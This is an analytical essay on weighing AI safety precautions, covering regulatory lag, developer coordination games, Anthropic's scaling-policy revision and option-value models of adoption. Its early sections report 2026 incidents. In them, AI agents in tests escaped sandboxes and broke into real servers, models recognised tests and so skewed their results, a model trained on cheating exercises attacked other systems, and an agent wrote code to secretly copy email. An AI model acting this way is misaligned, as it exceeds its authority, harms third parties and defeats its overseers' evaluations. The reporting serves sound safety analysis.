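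AISI had left the connection open so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had also thought it unnecessary to tell models with safety training to leave real people alone. Its judgment about the connection may well have been right at first, but the safeguard became inadequate because it was not updated for newer models.

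AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. AISI is now adding one, along with finer network controls, and will require testers to justify any internet access. It already used such controls in all its other tests but, like OpenAI, had not applied the stronger measure where it was needed.

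OpenAI's response was late for a different reason. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May and broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI had about six and a half weeks to act. The agents moved much faster. When one of them set up a new message board on 8 July, more than 50 posted on it within a few hours. The 30-minute rule exists because a warning that takes days to reach the right manager is not much use against agents that act this quickly.

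### When abilities grow faster than rules

A company can change its monitoring in weeks, but a law takes much longer. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. In the 18 months it takes to prepare a rule, the length doubles four and a half times:

$$2^{18/4} \approx 23.$$

If officials begin work when AI can do one-hour tasks, the rule takes effect when it can do 23-hour tasks, which is about three working days. This extrapolates a trend that may not last, and the result depends heavily on the pace:

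| Time to prepare the rule | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times longer | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 11 times |

A task 23 times longer isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous, because some harms need only a short task and others need equipment that AI doesn't supply.

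Officials can use the same calculation to decide when to start preparing a rule. Suppose the rule must be in force before AI can do a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. With a doubling time of four months, officials need to start when AI can do tasks of about 1.8 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, they could wait until it can do tasks of about 6.7 hours. If they wait that long and the true doubling time is four months, the rule takes effect nearly eight months late. If they start at 1.8 hours and the true doubling time is seven months, it takes effect more than a year early. The same problem arises with an if-then commitment whenever the promised step takes time to prepare, so the trigger has to be well below the dangerous level.

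The European Union's AI Act shows how long the process can take. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it did so on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready and that many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, without arguing that the hazards had shrunk.

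The delay is not obviously wrong by the cost test. A duty costs companies more and may protect people less when nobody knows how to meet it. But the calculation should also include the harm to applicants that unfair screening could cause for another 16 months. The doubling of task length matters little here, because a hiring system can discriminate without completing long tasks. A better test is whether the EU could have kept the original date for duties that need no new standard. If some simple duties, such as keeping records of how a system is used, would have been worth their cost without a standard, postponing them with the rest was inadequate.

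### Why tests miss hazards

Planners often test a model to decide how strong its safeguards should be. If the test misses a hazard, the safeguard against it will probably be too weak. The earlier calculation showed how much harm can result from trusting a test that finds no hazard.

Tests can miss misbehaviour partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental OpenAI training run. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in 5 per cent of other runs. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of about 4 per cent, close to the true rate. If it recognises 98 per cent, they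 measure 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the true rate. The rise in recognition is therefore more worrying than the levels reported so far, although a model may also recognise tests without showing any sign of it.

In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took the real world for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but they show that a developer can't assume a model will behave better when it believes it is being tested.

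Tests can also fail to show what a model can do. After the July breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. A tester who tried the model only in that form could have concluded the danger was negligible. The agents behind most of the incident had also used an unusually large amount of reasoning, and they could do much more by sharing discoveries than any one of them could alone. A test of a single agent allowed little reasoning would reveal little of this.

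Some sets of test tasks have too few long tasks to measure the newest models. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible figures for the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and did not consider them robust. Such uncertainty can arise if, for example, only four tasks in a set take a person more than a day. Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate of its limit depends on those four, however many short tasks are added, and one lucky or unlucky result changes its success rate on them by 25 percentage points.

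Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million that a first scan had selected and found no other case as serious as the four. All four involved tests built by the same partner, which suggests that the worst problem was limited to that partner's tests.

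Less serious cases kept appearing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since restricted live internet access in internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The company's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but that is a weak test because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, even though laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after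 the summer.

### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Many security specialists attribute these incidents more to careless testing than to dangerous AI. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blame preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of a basic exercise. His company responded by adding guardrails and rules of engagement. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* cites Salvatore Stolfo's observation that none of the models "went rogue", because they were pursuing the goals they had been given.

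If this view is right, the remedy is better engineering rather than larger precautions. Suppose that break-ins during tests would do an expected 10 units of harm a year, and that checking the network before each test would prevent 90 per cent of that harm, with a downside of 0.1 units. A pause in development with a downside of 5 units could then prevent at most 1 more unit of harm, so it would be excessive for the same reason as delay in the release example.

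Anthropic's case fits this argument best. The connection was open by mistake, and in July the company described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making the models act as their developers intend). AISI's case fits only partly. Faulty instructions in some of its tasks led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The argument is weakest for OpenAI, whose agents got through a tested sandbox by finding previously unknown flaws, which a check of the settings would not have revealed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

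By the end of August, Anthropic had also moved away from a purely operational explanation of the incidents. It said its models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and it suspected that flawed training exercises were partly to blame. To test this, it trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it misbehaved more than the company's public models. The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't establish that training did so in the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't regard cheating as the only cause.

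In spring 2026 Anthropic had been producing training exercises faster than it could check them. Competition can encourage this kind of shortfall. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the exercises in use. Repairing exercises is slower and less certain than closing a network connection. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether developers' planned fixes would reliably address the root causes.

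OpenAI could not fully explain a later case either. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company disclosed in November that an agent had written code to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran it. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. An engineer can correct a wrong setting once someone finds it, but when developers don't know why a model acted as it did, they have less reason to believe that the easy fix has removed most of the danger. The case for a larger precaution depends on how much danger remains.

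## How rivals and attackers change what a measure achieves

The release example assumed that each guard removed 80 per cent of the harm from its hazard, whatever anyone else did. That is reasonable for fires and floods, which do not react to precautions. But a rival developer may keep going when one company slows down, and attackers can switch to a model without safeguards. A developer that feels safer may also build something more dangerous. These reactions can make a measure a bad choice even if it would work well against a passive hazard.

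### Two developers and one catastrophe

In another invented example, two developers are building similar AI systems, and a catastrophe from either system would cost each developer 60. Each can guard its own system at a cost of 10. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.3 if neither system is guarded, 0.2 if one is and 0.02 if both are.

| Who guards | Probability of catastrophe | Cost to first developer | Cost to second developer | Total |
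|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| First only | 0.2 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Second only | 0.2 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Both | 0.02 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 22.4 |

This game has two equilibria, which are pairs of choices that neither developer would want to change on its own. If both guard, a developer that stopped would save 10, but its expected loss would rise by 10.8, so both carry on. If neither guards, a developer that started would pay 10 to reduce its expected loss by only 6, so neither starts. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which both guard, but neither can bring it about alone.

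When only one developer has a guard, the guard is excessive for that developer, because it costs 10 and saves the developer 6. It is worthwhile for the pair, because it prevents 12 of expected harm and lowers the total from 36 to 34. It is also inadequate, since a second guard would lower the total to 22.4. The problem is that the other developer has no guard, though someone looking only at the first developer's accounts might think its guard was a waste.

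If the developers choose without seeing each other's choice, each has to guess. When the rival guards with probability $q$, guarding is better if

$$11.2q + 22(1-q) < 12q + 18(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must be above five sixths. A developer that is 80 per cent sure of its rival should still not guard.

If the price of guarding rises slightly, to 11, a developer whose rival guards bears 12.2 if it guards too and 12 if it doesn't, so it stops. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other does, each side does better by not guarding, although both would be better off if both guarded. It arises at any price between 10.8 and 16.8. Trust is enough to keep both developers guarding at the original price of 10, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would break its own promise to guard even if it expected the other to keep its promise. Commercial gain has the same effect as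 a higher price. Even at a price of 10, a developer would be tempted to go without a guard while its rival had one if this would win it business worth more than 0.8.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if the required safeguards weren't ready when a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It turned stronger measures for more capable models, such as protecting model files from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

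The policy's main reason resembles the game, because overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It also says the result could be a less safe world. That goes further than the game, where guarding alone lowers the pair's combined loss. But if a lone guard reduced the probability of catastrophe only to 0.25, the combined loss would be 40, and the pair as a whole would be worse off than with no guards.

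Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave some more practical reasons. The company still could not determine how large a biological risk its models posed, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had acted slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the stronger safeguards. The research institute RAND says its highest standard for protecting model files isn't currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

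Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a very damaging pause with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. An if-then promise that is too damaging to keep can therefore distort the test that is supposed to trigger it.

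Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this race a prisoner's dilemma, as is usual, but Karnofsky rejects the label. He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a pause as an opportunity, so his objection makes most sense as the claim that some rivals would rather race than have everyone slow down. Suppose the second developer thinks that all three probabilities of catastrophe are a tenth of the figures above. It then expects to lose 1.8 if neither developer guards and 10.12 if both do, so no agreement between the two would appeal to it. Evidence of danger or a penalty might change its mind. A fine of 10 for not guarding would make even this developer guard, while a fine just above 4 would be enough for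 two developers who accepted the original figures.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have spurred others to act. Karnofsky expects that people would mostly have seen it as crying wolf. In the game, suppose the second developer sees the first's choice before making its own, and won't guard unless the first does. The first developer's loss is 18 if neither guards, 11.2 if both do, and 22 if it guards alone. Guarding first is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being followed is above 37 per cent. On these figures, someone would want Anthropic to keep its pledge if they put that chance at a half, and to drop it if they put the chance at a fifth.

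The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that from its second version the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models until it does. It will also delay them for as long as it has a clear lead. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

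Both versions are therefore conditional, but Williams and Freund observe that the old one started from strong safeguards and would relax them if others did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do. In the game, the starting point determines the outcome. If two developers start by guarding and stop only if the other isn't guarding, both will keep guarding. If both start without guards and add them only when the other does, neither ever will, even though both are keeping their commitments.

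Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, a director of METR, who worries that a more flexible policy could lead to "frog-boiling", a gradual decline in which each small concession seems reasonable. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and think Anthropic's own reasoning should make it push harder for regulation. But they became more positive as they studied the policy. It requires regular public reports on risk, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

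Karnofsky predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Five months later OpenAI paused its model training, but after its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The game sets a developer's loss from a catastrophe at 60. If that loss were more than 100, the developer would do better to guard even if it were the only one doing so. A company whose models have just caused an incident may well raise its estimate of that loss.

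### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. Willison lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), the signatories said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

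AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability. An agreement limited to one country would leave out rivals elsewhere. According to DigiconAsia, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark think a meaningful pause would need several major laboratories in different countries to act under common rules. They warn that restraint between the United States and China could break down if either feared falling behind. In the game, a one-in-six doubt about the other side is enough for restraint to break down, which suggests how easily this could happen.

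Verification can reduce that doubt. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could check, arguing that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Later that month, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match that commitment.

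Outside evaluators interfere with a developer's work much less than a pause would, and they could let each developer see what the others are doing. In the original game, that information might be all the developers need to keep their guards. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because at a price of 11 each developer would drop its guard even if it knew that its rival still had one. Evaluators could then help to enforce a penalty, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

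Another approach is for one competitor to withdraw from the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned", safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI itself would presumably judge whether a rival was value-aligned.

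### What a safeguard on a closed model buys

A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own computers and can filter what users ask, but anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Attackers whom a closed model refuses can therefore turn to the best open one. Suppose 20 of 100 attackers would succeed with an unguarded closed model and 15 with the best open model. A perfect safeguard on the closed model then prevents only 5 successful attacks, so a developer that expected it to prevent all 20 would overestimate its benefit fourfold.

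Open models also catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the leading closed models, and in July AISI put two of the best open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. A safeguard on closed models therefore keeps a new ability from most attackers for only a few months.

The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. In an invented example, a new ability lets attackers do 6 units of harm a month until defenders adapt. A safeguard stops all misuse of closed models, and an open model with the same ability appears after four months.

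| Time defenders need | Harm with no safeguard | Harm with safeguard, defenders start at once | Harm with safeguard, defenders wait for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 months | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 12 months | 72 | 48 | 72 |

The safeguard prevents up to 24 units of harm if defenders start at once, but only delays the same harm by four months if they wait for the first attacks. A safeguard that costs 10 is worth having in the first case and excessive in the second, although it works equally well in both. If the lag were seven months, defenders who needed six months and started at once would suffer no harm.

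*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains how defenders could adapt to AI. Adapting here means reducing the harm from an AI ability while taking as given that the ability exists and how widely it has spread. The paper argues that safeguards on models become less effective as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and thieves may steal models that have them.

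Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. They class the company's possible responses as avoidance, defence and remedy. For avoidance, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. For defence, it could train employees to spot such emails and let fewer employees open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents among the real ones, so that whatever the criminal steals is less useful. None of these steps depends on which model the criminal uses.

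Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to adapt. They also suggest using the months when closed models are ahead of open ones for defence. If the most capable systems find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with widely available models, attacks are less likely to succeed. This requires safeguards that still allow defenders to use the closed models. If a filter blocked security researchers along with attackers, the researchers could not start this work until the open model arrived, as in the last column of the table.

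A few months help defenders most when they know what to fix and can fix it quickly. Software companies can often distribute a repair within weeks, but replacing old control systems at a power station may take years. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the dangers. They offer their adaptive measures as illustrations and make no claims about how well the measures would work, so each one still needs the cost test.

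The lag may change. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's, and said it had never advocated a ban on open models. If less distillation lengthened the lag by a month, the extra month would be worth up to 6 units in the example, but only if defenders were still using the time.

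### A climb to Armageddon

A safety measure can also change what its own developer does next. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, three philosophers, turn this into an argument against AI safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would improve her grip, but she would still fall, only from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

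1. Certain Failure: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting Worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go overall.
3. Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with the safety measure than without it.
4. Common Decency: if we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

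If all four claims are true, we shouldn't adopt the measure. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't obviously make the instruments more dangerous later. They present the argument as a puzzle and consider three kinds of reply.

In reply to optimists who deny that failure is certain, Cappelen and colleagues argue that making accidents rarer isn't enough, because it postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the danger would sometimes outpace safety, and a later lapse would do more damage.

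It is too strong to assume that the later failure is certain, but the argument can hold without that assumption. Suppose that failure is certain without the measure and does 10 units of harm, while a failure with the measure would do 30. The measure still increases expected harm if the probability of the later failure is above one third. If the later failure would do 1,000 units of harm, a probability above 1 per cent is enough. Optimists therefore have to show that the measure reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the harm a failure would do.

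A second group of measures would limit the damage from a failure, as a net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues argue that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that such measures can also affect when failures happen. If harm grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. A failure that is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8 does 34 units on average, although the average date is the same. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea even if they helped the climber get higher, because she could also grab them to slow her fall.

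Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call Holists, consider more than the first failure. Some think a serious first failure would teach people more, or that AI's benefits would outweigh a disaster. In the most telling version of the objection, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but we obviously should save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that we can't be sure the later disasters are coming with AI. Losing the village might also prompt safety measures that save the town, while an AI industry that looked safe might attract more money and reach the final disaster sooner.

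Getting Worse seems the weakest premise. Cappelen and colleagues treat Holism as a challenge to Comparison, but in the village example the first disaster will be larger and the outcome can still be better overall. Suppose an early AI failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one would do 100. If the later one will happen either way, preventing the early one reduces the total from 110 to 100. Allowing the early failure would be better only if it lowered the chance of the later one by more than 10 percentage points. It might do that by frightening people into taking precautions, but then the argument against safety measures depends on later safety measures working. People can also learn from much smaller events. The break-ins of 2026 killed nobody, yet they led OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI to strengthen their monitoring and isolation.

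Comparison is harder to dismiss, because AI keeps getting more powerful while a safeguard postpones the first failure. It is especially plausible when a safeguard lets a developer release something it would otherwise have held back, as Anthropic's biology filter did for Fable 5. If a safeguard halves the harm a given model would do, but leads the developer to release a model three times as dangerous, expected harm rises by half. A coordinated slowdown is different because it limits how powerful AI becomes while safety work continues. Cappelen and colleagues say that taking their conclusion seriously could mean banning some AI research or restricting hardware.

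## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Slowing AI development or delaying a safety measure helps only if someone uses the extra time to learn or build something.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a country must decide whether to log an ancient forest. Logging is worth 10. Preserving the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal odds, and the country will know which in a year. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so logging now looks slightly better. But if the country waits, it can log if preservation turns out to be worth 0 and preserve if it turns out to be worth 18, for an average of 14. It should therefore wait unless the delay loses more than 4 in value. The 4 gained by keeping the choice open is called its option value.

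Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. When one option is irreversible and more evidence is coming, even a planner who doesn't mind risk should lean towards the option that leaves the choice open. If no evidence is coming, keeping the choice open has no value, because the country will face the same comparison in a year.

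People who want early precautions usually see the spread of AI as irreversible, while people who want to wait worry that laws will not be repealed. The same calculation applies to both concerns. In a hypothetical example, a hazard is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and everyone will know which in a year. If it is real, it will do 18 units of harm unless a rule prevents it. The rule imposes a burden of 1 unit in the first year and 7 afterwards.

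| Choice | Average gain if 1 of the 18 units falls in the first year | Average gain if 10 of the 18 units fall in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 1 | 1 |
| Rule that expires after a year unless renewed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| No rule until the evidence arrives | 5 | 0.5 |

Waiting is best if a real hazard would do less than 2 units of harm in the first year. If it would do more than 9, even a permanent rule is better than waiting. The temporary rule does well in both columns because legislators can still undo it. These comparisons assume that the evidence arrives whether or not the rule is in force. If the rule stops the activity that would reveal the hazard, legislators won't have the evidence they need to decide whether to renew it.

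*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar lesson for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when learning is slow and tipping points may come fast.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that a delay is an option in this sense only if it comes with a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A government that waits for evidence about a model that anyone can download has no credible right to act later, because the government can't recall the copies once the evidence arrives.

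### Evidence that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a new technology that could spread through the whole economy. The technology improves faster than the old one, but it may bring a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back to the old one. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Their confidence grows at the same rate however few industries use the technology, so they can learn by waiting.

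In a simple case where the two technologies suit every industry equally well, an industry should adopt the new one when

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(k-1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the industry's immediate gain from using the new technology, whose quality, $Q_N$, is higher than the old one's, $Q_O$. The right side is the expected loss, where $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the probability that the industry would be stuck. The bracket adds up the output the industry would lose and the damage it would do over all later years. In it, $k$ is the damage as a multiple of output, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

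Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, the condition implies that nobody should adopt it for about the first 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

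A better technology spreads more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because they assume that its damage grows along with its quality, so a fast-growing technology that goes wrong does much more harm. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), they hold the damage constant instead. Adoption is then much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up further. They think growing damage fits AI better, since disinformation, for instance, does more harm when AI writes it more convincingly. They also warn that nobody knows the parameter values with any confidence, so the figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't serve as a timetable.

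### Evidence that comes only from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) keeps most of this reasoning but assumes that evidence of harm comes only from using the technology, as in Gans's two-path model.

There are two periods. Full use brings a benefit $b$ in each period and does damage $d$ if the technology is harmful, which has probability $\mu$. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor $\delta$. If full use reveals any harm and people can then stop, adopting at once is worth

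$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b.$$

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 and has a 0.4 probability of causing damage of 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Adopting it brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But with probability 0.6 it proves harmless and brings a further benefit worth 0.9 after discounting, so adopting at once is worth −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34. A planner who waits learns nothing and faces the same expected loss from adopting later.

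Now suppose that laboratory study would reveal half of all harms during the first period, and that using the technology would reveal none in time. Of 100 such technologies, 40 are harmful, and laboratory study would identify 20 of them. A quarter of the remaining 80 are harmful, so using one of them is worth 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18. Adopting at once brings the same later gain but adds the first-period loss of 0.2, for a total of −0.02.

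| Can people stop using it? | Where the evidence comes from | Adopt fully at once | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Use reveals all harm | +0.34 | 0 |
| Yes | Laboratory reveals half | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| No | Use reveals all harm | −0.38 | 0 |
| No | Laboratory reveals half | −0.38 | +0.18 |

The −0.38 is the sum of an expected loss of 0.2 in each of the two periods, with the second loss discounted. The evidence still arrives, but nobody can act on it.

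From the formula above, reversible adoption is worthwhile when

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b},$$

which is about 0.49 with these numbers. Gans's January 2024 draft prints $d - \delta b$ in the denominator. That would raise the limit to 0.90 and recommend adopting a technology that was very probably harmful. The slip doesn't affect the main argument, and the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, still says that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

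A limited trial is a natural compromise when adoption is irreversible. Suppose the probability that a trial reveals harm equals the share of uses it covers, but those uses must continue whatever the result.

| Probability of harm | Best share to adopt first | Value of that plan | Value of adopting fully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 59% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | 46% | 0.09 | −0.10 |
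| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

Without any prospect of learning, a planner should adopt fully whenever the probability of harm is below one third and never above it. Learning makes the optimist at 0.30 hold back and persuades the mild pessimist at 0.35 to try. At 0.40 even the best trial loses more than it teaches. (Gans's draft recommends a trial of about 31 per cent there, but by its own expression for the planner's payoff that trial is worth about −0.09.)

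### Which kind of evidence AI provides

Acemoglu and Lensman say that people can recognise many misuses of a new technology gradually, without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory studies can reveal only the direct effects. For example, AI that writes essays may demotivate students at first but later give them better personal tuition. No test before release would show how schools will adapt. He accepts that laboratory studies work for products such as drugs, where the process being studied is the same outside the laboratory.

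Acemoglu and Lensman are right about some AI hazards, and Gans is right about others. The 2025 trial with novices measured help with laboratory biology without waiting for an attack, which is the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman describe. The effect of AI on young people's employment is closer to Gans's case, where evidence comes from use. Learning from use is a very bad approach when the first evidence of harm would be a catastrophe. In the reversible example, adopting at once stops being worthwhile when the damage rises above 3.85, because the planner suffers that damage in the first period in order to learn about it.

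In all the models, the case for a pause depends on what would be learned during it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* makes this point in its summary of Gans's work. In the laboratory example, waiting has no value unless the study would reveal more than a quarter of harms. If it would reveal more than 72 per cent, waiting is better than even a fully reversible trial by use.

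Several proposals try to get both kinds of evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting industries adopt AI freely where it could do little damage, and making industries where it could do a lot wait for a set time. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, then use its results to permit or withdraw the system. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

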